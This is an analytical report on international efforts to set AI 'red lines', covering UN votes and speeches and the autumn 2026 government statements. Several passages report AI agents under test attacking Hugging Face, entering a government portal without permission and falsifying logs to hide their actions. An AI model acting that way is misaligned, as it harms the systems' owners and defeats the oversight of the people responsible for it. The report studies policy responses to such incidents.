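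The UNESCO recommendation clearly states that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". But it is soft law, so a government that ignores it breaks no treaty. Further down the same page, the organisers say more accurately that it "explicitly calls for prohibiting" such systems.

The figure of 193 is also weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because UNESCO's members adopted the recommendation by acclamation. A government that disliked the sentence on surveillance did not have to vote against it. The United States was not among the 193, because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and did not return until 2023.

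Some members' conduct since then gives little reason to think the recommendation restrains them. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that digital surveillance was becoming "an increasingly powerful tool of repression" in several countries. He named Angola, Myanmar and Serbia, all UNESCO members (Türk, 2026, *HRC63*). He did not say that they used AI for this or monitored whole populations, so his remark does not prove that any of them ignored the recommendation.

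The claim that all UNESCO members have adopted a ban is therefore wrong in the sense that matters most for the campaign, because the Global Call asks for rules with enforcement. The recommendation is still somewhat useful to the campaigners, because negotiators could copy its wording into a treaty, and a government that refused would have to explain why it had accepted that wording in 2021.

Two of the campaign's other precedents are weaker than the organisers suggest. They credit the UN Declaration on Human Cloning of 2005 with establishing a "crucial global norm". The declaration is not binding, and the General Assembly adopted it by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain, which had already banned reproductive cloning, voted against it because the wording could also cover cloning for medical research. The Biological Weapons Convention is a binding treaty, but it has no inspectors,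 and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it.

### Who signed

At its launch, the Global Call for AI Red Lines had more than 200 individual signatories and 70 organisations. The individuals included ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. Ten months later, in July 2026, it had more than 300 individuals and 90 organisations, and the number of former leaders and ministers had risen to 11. So most of the prominent signatories had signed before the launch.

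The call's website profiles 65 of its individual signatories. Four once led a country or its government: Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, Mary Robinson of Ireland, Francisco Sagasti of Peru and Enrico Letta of Italy. At least five others are former ministers, including Yanis Varoufakis, who was finance minister of Greece. Former leaders know how governments negotiate and can often still reach the people who do it. But they no longer have to defend a budget, an army or an industry, so they risk very little by signing, and their signatures do not commit their countries.

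Only two of the 65 appear to hold a post in a national government: Audrey Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador, and Adetola Salau advises Nigeria's education minister. Six more are serving legislators: two members of the European Parliament, two members of the British House of Lords, an Italian deputy and a California state senator. The senator, Scott Wiener, wrote AI safety legislation for his state, and Brando Benifei was one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the EU's AI Act. Their signatures suggest that some people who write AI laws want international prohibitions. None of the eight signed on behalf of a government, and none of the 65 was a serving minister or head of government.

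The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* reported that scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first signatories. By July 2026 the 65 profiles included six people at these companies and at Google itself, among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. Their signatures are stronger evidence of sincere concern than a retired politician's, because the agreement they want could restrict their own work. But none of the six is a chief executive, and none of the companies signed as an organisation.

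One well-known developer, Z.ai, signed the Call. The Chinese company joined the Seoul commitments under the name Zhipu and had published no safety framework by December 2025. Its signature again shows that endorsing a limit nobody has yet defined can require little of a developer.

At least three other Chinese organisations signed, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Four prominent academics at Chinese institutions also signed, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan, both at Tsinghua University. Chinese research institutes work under closer political supervision than most Western ones, so they probably would not have signed an appeal that offended their government. The signatures suggest that Beijing tolerates the idea of red lines, though they do not show that it would accept one.

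### How governments and UN officials have responded

The campaign lists no governments among its signatories, but their absence should not be counted as a refusal. The form on its website invites "individuals and organizations of significant standing or achievement" to sign, and the organisers never offered governments a text to adopt. A better test is whether governments have taken up the proposal in their own statements and negotiations.

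The Global Call reports engaging with diplomats from more than twenty countries and holding six workshops in five countries within six months. People from the EU, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Denmark attended. The Future Society (2026) also built on the campaign at the seventh Athens Roundtable, a conference in London on 4 December 2025 that over 140 people attended. Governments often send officials to such meetings to listen, so their presence shows little more than interest.

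The organisers say the same six dangers came up "independently" at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. But the same campaign convened all the workshops, and all six dangers are on its own list of examples, so the agreement is weaker evidence of shared concern than it would be if the workshops had been independent.

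In describing developments since the launch, the organisers also write that political leaders "ranging from" the Chinese premier Li Qiang to Vice-President Vance and Pope Francis have supported binding international guardrails. Pope Francis died five months before the launch. Vance did speak in Paris of "international regulatory regimes", but only ones that would foster AI, so counting him as a supporter of binding guardrails is misleading.

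Türk is the clearest example of a serving official using the campaign's language. In his speech of 7 September 2026, he called for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety and said that advanced AI could pose an existential risk. At the very least, he wanted the countries that host AI or belong to its supply chains to unite behind "agreed red lines", with independent verification. Farge reported that a spokesperson for Türk's office linked his remarks to the attack by OpenAI's agents in July. That attack was not an isolated case, since Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 events in which agents under test took unauthorized action against real systems or people, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

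Türk did not mention the Global Call. The Call addresses all governments, whereas his proposal singled out those that host or supply AI companies. Their consent matters most, because a ban on building something has little effect in a country where nobody can build it. Like the campaigners, he did not specify the red lines, although elsewhere in the speech he supported a ban on weapons that kill without human involvement.

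A week later, Türk turned his attention to companies. The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI* reported that he wanted them to strengthen automated monitoring of their models, share what they had learned from safety incidents and adopt common safety standards. These are ordinary limits that companies can adopt without waiting for a treaty.

Türk's support helps the campaign but is weak evidence of how governments view limits on AI. He works for the UN and has no industry to protect. He won his second term in July 2026 despite opposition from the United States and Russia. The Trump administration had stopped taking part in the Human Rights Council the year before, so the government with the most frontier developers was absent from the body he was addressing.

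As the deadline approached, the organisers said less about an agreement in 2026 and more about preparing for one. In July the campaign's website still gave the deadline and listed remaining opportunities, such as the Global Dialogue, the September session of the General Assembly and France's presidency of the G7, which runs until 31 December. In August The Future Society described its aim as "building consensus and coalitions around AI red lines", without giving a date. When nine governments and nine companies issued the Paris Call in November, CeSIA complained that it lacked enforcement power.

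### Vagueness, verification and the great powers

Critics can point out that many of the proposed red lines are too vague to enforce. Supporters answer that definitions improve with work. Power-seeking is one of the hardest cases. The essay on the OECD site suggests forbidding actions that give an AI system "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", but that could include an assistant installing better software at its user's request. Lawmakers could add a list of exceptions, as the essay also suggests. Vagueness is a good reason to begin with red lines that are easier to define, but not to reject red lines altogether.

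The campaigners cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for verification. Its inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, which shows that rivals will sometimes admit inspectors to very sensitive sites. AI is harder to inspect in one respect, because models, unlike chemical weapons, can be copied. An inspector who watched a company delete a forbidden model could not be sure that no copy remained. The precedent is more relevant to data centres, which are large and fixed in place, than to the models inside them.

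Others worry that red lines would hold back innovation. Communications of the ACM reported that when one of the organisers raised this at the UN event in September 2025, the physicist Anthony Aguirre replied that unregulated development is not the same as progress. This is true, but how much a red line would hold back innovation depends on what it bans. A ban on AI in nuclear command would barely affect the industry, while a ban on systems able to improve themselves greatly without human authorization could affect research that leading companies regard as central to their future.

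The most serious difficulty is that the United States and China, which build most of the leading models, may refuse to accept red lines. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* summarizes the views of the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that no international instrument can bind an American government that considers control over its own AI development a strategic necessity. He thinks other countries should concentrate on governing how people use AI within their borders.

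The campaigners reply that coalitions of smaller states produced the treaties on landmines and nuclear weapons without the largest military powers. The nuclear treaty is a discouraging model because no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A red line on AI behaviour that neither the United States nor China accepted would have the same problem, since it would forbid almost nothing that its members could do.

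Smaller states might still influence foreign developers through access to their markets. Some researchers doubt this would work well, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents for the stricter countries. Others argue that serious safety rules require changes to the model itself, and that developers would apply the strictest rules worldwide because making a separate version for each market is expensive. The second argument is more plausible for behaviour red lines than for most regulation, since a company cannot satisfy them with documents alone. But it holds only if the market is too valuable to leave, and a company might withdraw its best model from a small country instead.

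Red lines on the use of AI depend much less on the great powers. A country can forbid its own police to use AI for mass surveillance, or companies to deceive its citizens with artificial humans, whatever the United States and China decide. In the twenty jurisdictions, prohibitions on what people do with AI are nearly four times as common as prohibitions on what AI systems can do. Governments that want an agreement soon could start with uses that many of them already forbid. But the scientists who met in Beijing were worried about the behaviour of AI systems, and limits on that would be very hard to achieve without the consent of the United States and China.

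## Votes and speeches on AI at the United Nations, 2025–2026

The United States and China have both explained at the United Nations how they view international control of AI. UN records are in some ways better evidence than summit declarations, because governments can explain their votes and any government can request a recorded vote. Between August 2025 and September 2026, the General Assembly created two bodies for AI, voted on the membership of one, and heard more than 120 delegations speak about AI.

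### A resolution that passed without a vote

On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue by consensus, after months of negotiations (Mishra and Manger, 2025, *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*). The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025), gives the Panel 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. Each year they write a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of existing research. The Panel can therefore describe a danger, and perhaps report whether anyone could test for it, but it has no mandate to recommend a ban.

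The Dialogue meets for at most two days a year. Its seven themes include "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, human rights, open-source software and the shortage of computing power and skills in developing countries. The resolution contains no prohibition or risk threshold, and neither body's mandate includes proposing one. Both bodies must rely on existing UN resources and voluntary donations, and the Assembly may reconsider their terms in the session that begins in September 2027.

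The mandate also excludes military AI, and negotiators tightened this exclusion during drafting. In June 2025 the second revised draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), mentioned the "non-military domain" only when describing an earlier agreement. The next draft included a statement that the resolution did not touch military development or use. By 17 July a further draft had extended the exclusion to everything the Panel and the Dialogue would do, and this wording remained in the final text. So neither body may work on AI in nuclear command or on autonomous weapons, two of the Global Call's ten examples of red lines. The drafts do not show which governments wanted this. Some may have been protecting their armed forces, and others may have preferred to keep the subject in the existing talks on weapons.

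Governments that welcomed the resolution mostly praised it for reasons unrelated to limits on AI. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Denmark, speaking for the EU, said the consensus showed that the UN was still relevant to fast-moving technology. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but still expected help building AI capacity and a real part in decisions.

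The UN's account of the meeting records no American objection to the AI resolution. At the same meeting, the United States demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. The American delegation was evidently willing to object alone, so it probably chose not to object to the AI resolution. It may have thought the two AI bodies were harmless because they had no power over anyone. But less than a month later, an American official told the Security Council that his government rejected global governance of AI, so the consensus in August had hidden a serious disagreement.

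### The vote on the Panel's members

The disagreement became visible on 12 February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Secretary-General's list of 40 members for the Panel. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not take a recorded position.

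The American representative registered a "strong objection" to the Panel "as currently constituted" and called both the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Changing the Panel's members would not have met the second objection, although the phrase "as currently constituted" might suggest that her government would have accepted a different Panel. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

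Ukraine abstained over the expert nominated by Russia, not over limits on AI. Its representative supported the Panel but objected to the nominee, who he said helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. Ukraine also joined a statement welcoming the Panel, which Cyprus delivered for the EU and 15 other countries. The UN's account gives no reason for the votes of Paraguay and Tunisia.

The 117 votes in favour of the Panel are weak evidence of support for limits. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted yes, but so did Russia and China, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*. The explanations of vote were about matters other than limits. Britain asked the experts to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Iran wanted developing countries to be heard.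 Seven months later Russia told the Security Council that states should decide on controls at the national level, so a government could vote for the Panel and still oppose international limits.

The American vote is more informative. The United States opposed nearly all of its allies over a body that can only write reports, and drew public regret from Mexico and the Group of 77. If it merely disliked strict regulation, it could have stayed silent, as it had in August. The vote suggests that the administration objects to any UN role in AI governance, even an advisory one. It is weaker evidence of whether Washington would accept a particular limit it had negotiated elsewhere.

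### The Security Council in 2025 and 2026

The United States was once more willing to discuss AI at the UN. Britain organised the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States, under President Biden, convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, chaired the December meeting.

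At the Security Council debate that South Korea held on 24 September 2025, many speakers were mainly concerned with war. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* summarizes the speeches. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, called for a legally binding ban by 2026 on autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Poland's president suggested that the Council could take the lead on rules for AI in armed conflict. Pakistan's defence minister said that its recent fighting with India was the first in which one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another. Yoshua Bengio, an invited expert, warned of losing control of advanced systems, but few of the governments in the UN's summary took this up.

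A year later, France held the Security Council's presidency and called a meeting for 23 September 2026 on the risks of frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from a research centre at New York University, calls it the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable systems. The meeting came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government website in June and read non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

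As at the summits, the chair chooses the subject of the meeting. The new subject is therefore better evidence of France's priorities, and of how much the July attack had alarmed people, than of a change of mind among the Council's fifteen members.

The invited speakers were Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Some of their requests were more specific than most government proposals. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can be monitored and kept safe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

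Amodei's example is a red line on how AI is used, and it is relatively easy for governments to accept because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop biological weapons by any means. His other proposal, a system for states to evaluate frontier models and verify commitments, would require more of them. The Convention has never had inspectors, and governments that didn't want outsiders in their laboratories would probably not want them in their data centres either.

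All five permanent members took clear positions at the meeting. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) covers four of them, and *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report for the news agency Xinhua, covers all five.

| Government | What it supported | What it opposed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National expertise and institutions; sharing best practices | A pause in development; a global regulator |
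| China | Stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation | Technological monopoly by "certain major Powers" |
| France | Common rules made within the UN; a global governance mechanism | Letting capabilities outrun people's ability to control them |
| United Kingdom | Government action on safety and company transparency; AI as a priority of its G20 presidency | Leaving public protection to technology companies |
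| Russia | Human control of AI; talks between governments, based on consensus | Controls decided above the national level |

### American objections to global governance

The American position on international institutions hardly changed between the two meetings. Klare (2025) reports in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* that in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI. A year later he told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

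President Trump had used stronger language on 22 September 2026 in the General Debate, the yearly series of speeches by leaders and ministers. He called AI "super intelligence" and said his country would not accept any "globalist scheme" to control it. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He also boasted of a large lead over China and promised to keep it, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Like Vance in Paris, Trump presented international control as a threat to American leadership in AI.

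The administration did accept some need for caution and cooperation. Trump said that the United States would watch the technology closely. Kratsios said that his government was committed to diplomacy on emerging technology and to advancing the frontier "safely and responsibly", and that bodies like the Council could usefully share best practices. He had been more dismissive in 2025, when he listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the "ideological fixations" that endangered progress. The change in tone was limited, though. A week before the 2026 meeting, Trump had called the idea that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*.

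Kratsios also argued for keeping control at the national level: "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." On this view, governments should build their own expertise before anyone designs a global system. The premise is reasonable, since few governments have staff who can evaluate a frontier model. But it is an odd reason to oppose the Scientific Panel, which exists to help governments understand AI and cannot tell them what to do about it. The American vote in February fits the argument only if Washington thinks UN-appointed experts would be biased or would prepare the way for regulation, and the February statement suggests that the worry was regulation.

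An administration can reject "global governance" of AI and still agree to something narrower. The Korea Times reported that American and Chinese officials had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. This would be a very mild limit, since it would only require the two governments to report incidents, and it would involve no UN body. But the discussions suggest that Washington's refusal at the UN is partly about who would make the rules and whom they would cover.

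### What China and France asked for

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for a global system of AI governance "based on consensus," with technical standards and emergency measures, as soon as possible. *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site CNews that relays a Politico report, describes the American and Chinese positions as exact opposites and says China called for restrictions on AI.

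The quotations from Fu's speech support a weaker description. He said that "tech giants" should accept regulation by law and oversight by the public, which China already requires of its own companies. But he named no capability that developers should not build and no outside inspection that China would accept. A system based on consensus would also give every participant, including China, a veto. He spent much of the rest of the speech accusing the United States, without naming it, of seeking "digital hegemony" and forcing other countries to choose its technology over China's.

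Chinese officials had made similar statements before Fu's. In September 2025 Ma Zhaoxu, then the executive vice-minister for foreign affairs, told the Council that the world urgently needed a consensus on governing AI. The next day, at the launch of the Global Dialogue, he called the UN's new bodies "a significant step forward in global AI governance" (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). China has been consistent, but its support for global governance has not yet required it to give anything up. As long as the United States is certain to refuse an agreement, Beijing can call for one and earn the goodwill of developing countries without saying what it would concede.

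France came closer than any other permanent member to asking for a limit on development. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that the growth of AI's capabilities must keep pace with people's ability to understand, evaluate and control the risks. Taken literally, this would require developers to slow down whenever safety research fell behind. The statement also went clearly further than France's contribution in 2025. According to the UN's brief summary of that debate, France's delegate said that AI should serve peace and the common good, and mentioned a partnership on AI that France had founded with Canada.

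But President Macron had told the General Assembly the day before that France intended to take part in the race to develop frontier models. He wanted every region to have its own computing power and language models, and to be able to audit the systems it used. A government can want to compete and still want rules that apply to all competitors. It is less likely to slow its own companies while others continue, and nothing in the French speeches suggests that France would.

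Russia's position on who should decide was closer to the American one. Its representative accepted that humans must control AI but wanted each state to choose the controls. He also wanted any international talks to be limited to governments, which would exclude the companies and researchers France had invited. Russia and the United States can each veto a Council resolution, so their shared preference for national control makes a binding limit from the Council very unlikely for now.

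### Governments without a frontier developer

In the 2025 debate, some governments of countries without a frontier AI developer wanted international rules, often because they feared the power of countries that have one. Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted a global framework to "limit the adverse consequences" of a few countries and companies having so much power. He said Africa had suffered after every important invention, and gave the Atlantic slave trade and gunpowder as examples. Panama's foreign minister called for a regulatory framework covering both the development and deployment of AI, which went further than most speeches because rules on development would apply before anyone used a model.

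The same governments also want more AI. Panama's framework was meant to ensure equal access as well as regulation. Algeria's foreign minister pointed out that Africa has 18% of the world's population but 1% of the world's capacity to store and process data. He did not want the continent to be left behind, or to become a "lab rat" for testing other countries' technology. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism".

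These two wishes can conflict. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation was on the team that worked on the Global Digital Compact of 2024. She told Goldberg, who hosts the podcast Global Dispatches, that when governments negotiated the compact, some developing countries resisted language on AI safety because they suspected it was "a way to prevent access". Some thought of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five states kept their weapons and the rest promised not to acquire any.

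Dwan now sees more agreement that governments need to talk about safety and managing risk. This is one well-placed person's impression, and the explanations of vote in February were still mostly about inclusion. The suspicion she describes could also make it harder for campaigners to win support. A ban on some dangerous kind of model would have almost no effect on a country like Sierra Leone today, but its government might oppose the ban if it expected the rule to keep Africa permanently dependent on American and Chinese companies. Such governments could more easily support an agreement that also offered access to safe models, but their votes would then be weaker evidence that they cared about the ban.

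### The first Global Dialogue

Governments without frontier developers have an equal place in the Global Dialogue, which began its first full session in Geneva on 6 July 2026. At its launch in September 2025, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, named three challenges, starting with the concentration of AI in a few countries. The other two were rules that lagged behind the technology and AI's demand for energy (Baerbock, 2025, *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*).

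Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the co-chairs, said the Geneva session attracted more than 4,000 participants from 170 countries and over 1,500 written submissions (Donmez, 2026). These figures show wide interest, but the UN has only 193 members, so most of the submissions cannot have been single statements by governments. The Dialogue is also open to companies, researchers and campaigners. The total does not show how many governments wrote, or how many of those asked for a prohibition.

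The organisers of the Global Call had hoped that an outcome document from Geneva would summarize a list of red lines. Governments were unlikely to endorse such a list there, because the founding resolution provides only for a summary by the two co-chairs, which governments do not have to approve. Even a page on red lines in that summary would show only that some participants had raised the subject. Neither co-chair mentioned red lines in the remarks that Donmez reports. Tammsaar said that the risks were "very real" but that governments should not "stop the innovation". His co-chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, spoke about the value of a forum open to everyone.

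Under the resolution, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, which will meet in New York in 2027, are to consult governments on "common understandings" about the priorities for governing AI. Governments would have to agree on these understandings. The campaign's deadline is the end of 2026, so the UN process it was relying on would reach that stage too late.

Some UN officials in effect accepted that agreement among all members would come too slowly. Baerbock said in Geneva that governments need not wait for a structure that all 193 members accept, and could begin by protecting children. Guterres called for a child-safety pledge by governments and companies. In September he suggested that the countries with the most advanced AI agree on some common guardrails among themselves, and said a serious international summit would make sense "at the right moment".

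The Scientific Panel worked faster, issuing a preliminary report less than five months after the Assembly appointed its members. The report discussed AI's possible use as a destructive tool and the difficulty of controlling it, according to Business Standard. In September the Panel published a brief on the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. The Panel could not prescribe limits in either document, but the brief gives governments an account of the attack from an official body that most of them voted to appoint.

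### What 128 mentions of AI can show

When the General Debate ended on 28 September 2026, the new president of the Assembly, Khalilur Rahman, said that 128 of the 194 delegations had spoken about AI, up from five in 2022. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) also reports his claim that more delegations had raised AI than climate change or human rights.

Rahman's spokesperson gave different figures the next day. News' *60% of leaders mention AI at UN General Assembly speech* (2026) cites the spokesperson's preliminary estimate that over 60% of speakers had mentioned AI, and an analysis that found references by 122 countries. She also said that nearly three-quarters had highlighted climate challenges. That would be about 145 delegations, well above 128, so the two climate figures conflict unless they measure different things. The small difference on AI could come from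 the counting method. For example, a search for "artificial intelligence" might miss a speaker who used "super intelligence" instead, as Trump did.

Headlines about "leaders" are also slightly misleading. *第81届联合国大会一般性辩论闭幕* (尚, 2026) reports that 113 of the 194 speakers were heads of state or government. Even if all 113 mentioned AI, at least 15 of the 128 mentions came from ministers or other representatives.

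The rise is still far too large to be a counting error. The earlier debate took place in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, when few voters had used a chatbot. Four years later, most governments evidently thought that AI belonged in their most prominent speech of the year. This is good evidence that AI is on the diplomatic agenda, and campaigners for any limit on AI need it to be there.

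A mention of AI in a speech is much weaker evidence of what a government wants. The count of 128 treats the speeches four presidents gave on 22 September as the same, although their positions differed. Trump rejected international control. Macron asked for more oversight but also for more AI models. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil said that failing to regulate AI and large technology companies would be "an unforgivable historical omission". Lee Jae Myung of South Korea worried mainly that AI's benefits would be unevenly shared, and promised to set up a global hub to apply AI to problems such as health and food security.

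Governments that oppose limits on AI now have as much reason to talk about it as those that favour them, so a mention of AI is very weak evidence of a government's position. Signing the joint call for control of frontier AI is a more demanding test, and far fewer governments met it. Leaders from only 20 countries had signed by 21 September, the day before the debate opened.

Political scientists have better ways to use these speeches than counting mentions. Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2017), in *What Drives the International Development Agenda?*, used software to find the main development topics in General Debate speeches from 1970 to 2016 and examined which kinds of country raised them. They argue that the speeches contain valuable information about what states want. *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data* (2017), which introduced a public collection of the speeches, notes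 that the Assembly has always adopted many items without a formal vote. Speeches can therefore show differences between states that the voting record does not, as they did after the AI resolution of August 2025.

This method could separate speeches in the 2026 debate about access and economic growth from those about weapons or loss of control, but it would be less reliable at telling support from opposition. Panama's appeal for an international framework and the American attack on global governance share much of their vocabulary, so software that groups speeches by their words might put them together. Human readers would have to check whether each speaker asked for a specific rule, whom the rule would bind, and whether the speaker's own country would lose anything by it. No one appears to have published such an analysis of the 2026 speeches.

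## Joint statements and agreements among governments in autumn 2026

Between September and November 2026, governments returned to the dangers they had left out of the Paris and New Delhi declarations. Two groups of governments issued joint statements on frontier AI, the United Nations and Barbados held a summit on AI safety, and the United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. None of the four initiatives has legal force or contains a written prohibition.

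### Why governments returned to frontier risk

Several times in 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers on their own) entered real computer systems without permission. In the best-known case, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face in July. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times. In Australia, an OpenAI agent got into a government health data portal.

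The September statement by Finland, Norway and others refers to these events without naming a company. Its signatories wrote that they had recently seen AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". In Paris in November, governments and companies promised to share warnings of serious incidents, especially cyberattacks and loss of control. At the Barbados summit two weeks later, António Guterres spoke of systems behaving in ways that "even their developers did not always anticipate".

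The incidents probably helped cause the September statement, given its wording and timing, but they were not the only cause. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the Norwegian outlet VG that he and his Finnish partner had acted on concerns raised by people from AI companies, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Earlier that month, a former Anthropic researcher had warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development.

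The United States and China began to talk before the July attack on Hugging Face, so the incidents cannot explain why they started. In May, the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reported that officials were quietly exploring an emergency channel after Mythos alarmed them. Industry and government regarded Mythos, an Anthropic model, as an unprecedented cyberweapon. The two governments therefore reacted first to what a model could do, and the attack later gave them a concrete example of an incident that might cross a border.

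### The Finland–Norway statement

Støre and President Alexander Stubb of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September, while leaders were gathering at the UN. The text on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland makes three requests, each to a different group:

- Companies should develop "transparent safety protocols", including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
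- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The request to companies uses the word "mandatory", but no signatory promised to pass a law requiring the tests. If only a company's own protocol makes a test mandatory, the company can drop the test by rewriting the protocol.

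The September signatories went slightly further on thresholds than the ministers in Seoul did in 2024, because they proposed that states meet if a model crossed one. They did not suggest what the thresholds should be, who would decide that a model had crossed one, or what states could do at the meeting. The model would also already exist by the time governments met, so the arrangement would alert governments but would not keep anyone from building the model.

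Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Stubb told Politico that he would personally like a similar body within the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), a report on a Greek technology site. But he left the form open to avoid losing governments with reservations about the UN. He hoped the United States and China would eventually join, and thought some safeguards would serve both countries' interests.

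The organisers also chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause, so on this point the leaders asked for less than the heads of some of the companies concerned had proposed a few days earlier. The choice probably made it easier for governments that want more AI at home to sign, and it may also have reflected the organisers' own opinion. Stubb said neither he nor Støre took a doom-laden view of AI, although he named biological weapons, cyberattacks by agents and lethal autonomous systems as worries.

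The list had 22 names at the launch. One was Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and the other 21 were from 20 countries, with two from Finland. Eight of the 20 countries are members of the EU. The other 12 include Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. France, Italy and Poland were missing, as were the United States, China and Britain.

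The list grew over the next two months. Shortly before the Barbados summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, counted 32 states and the European Commission, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. That is about half of the roughly 65 states that a norm needs to reach its tipping point under Finnemore and Sikkink's rule of thumb. But the comparison makes the statement look closer to a norm than it is, because these governments have endorsed testing, reporting and exploring a new institution, and have not adopted a rule that anyone could break.

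A government could decline to endorse the September statement without snubbing a summit host, so endorsing it is better evidence of concern about frontier AI than endorsing the New Delhi declaration. Germany and Singapore endorsed both within seven months. They may have become more worried in between, but they may equally have held the same opinion in February and had no text that expressed it.

### The Paris Call

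Seven weeks after the Finnish and Norwegian launch, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and online. He said in a post, reproduced in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), that he had secured "commitments from everyone" on three priorities: independent and public assessment of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts, and developer accountability.

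The resulting text, the Paris Call, is more specific than Macron's post. *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), from the Arabic news site Arab48, describes a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks. Evaluators would use shared technical standards, so that people could compare the safety of different models, and would publish non-sensitive results in a standard form. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that these results would go into a public directory and that evaluations should cover both malicious use and loss of control.

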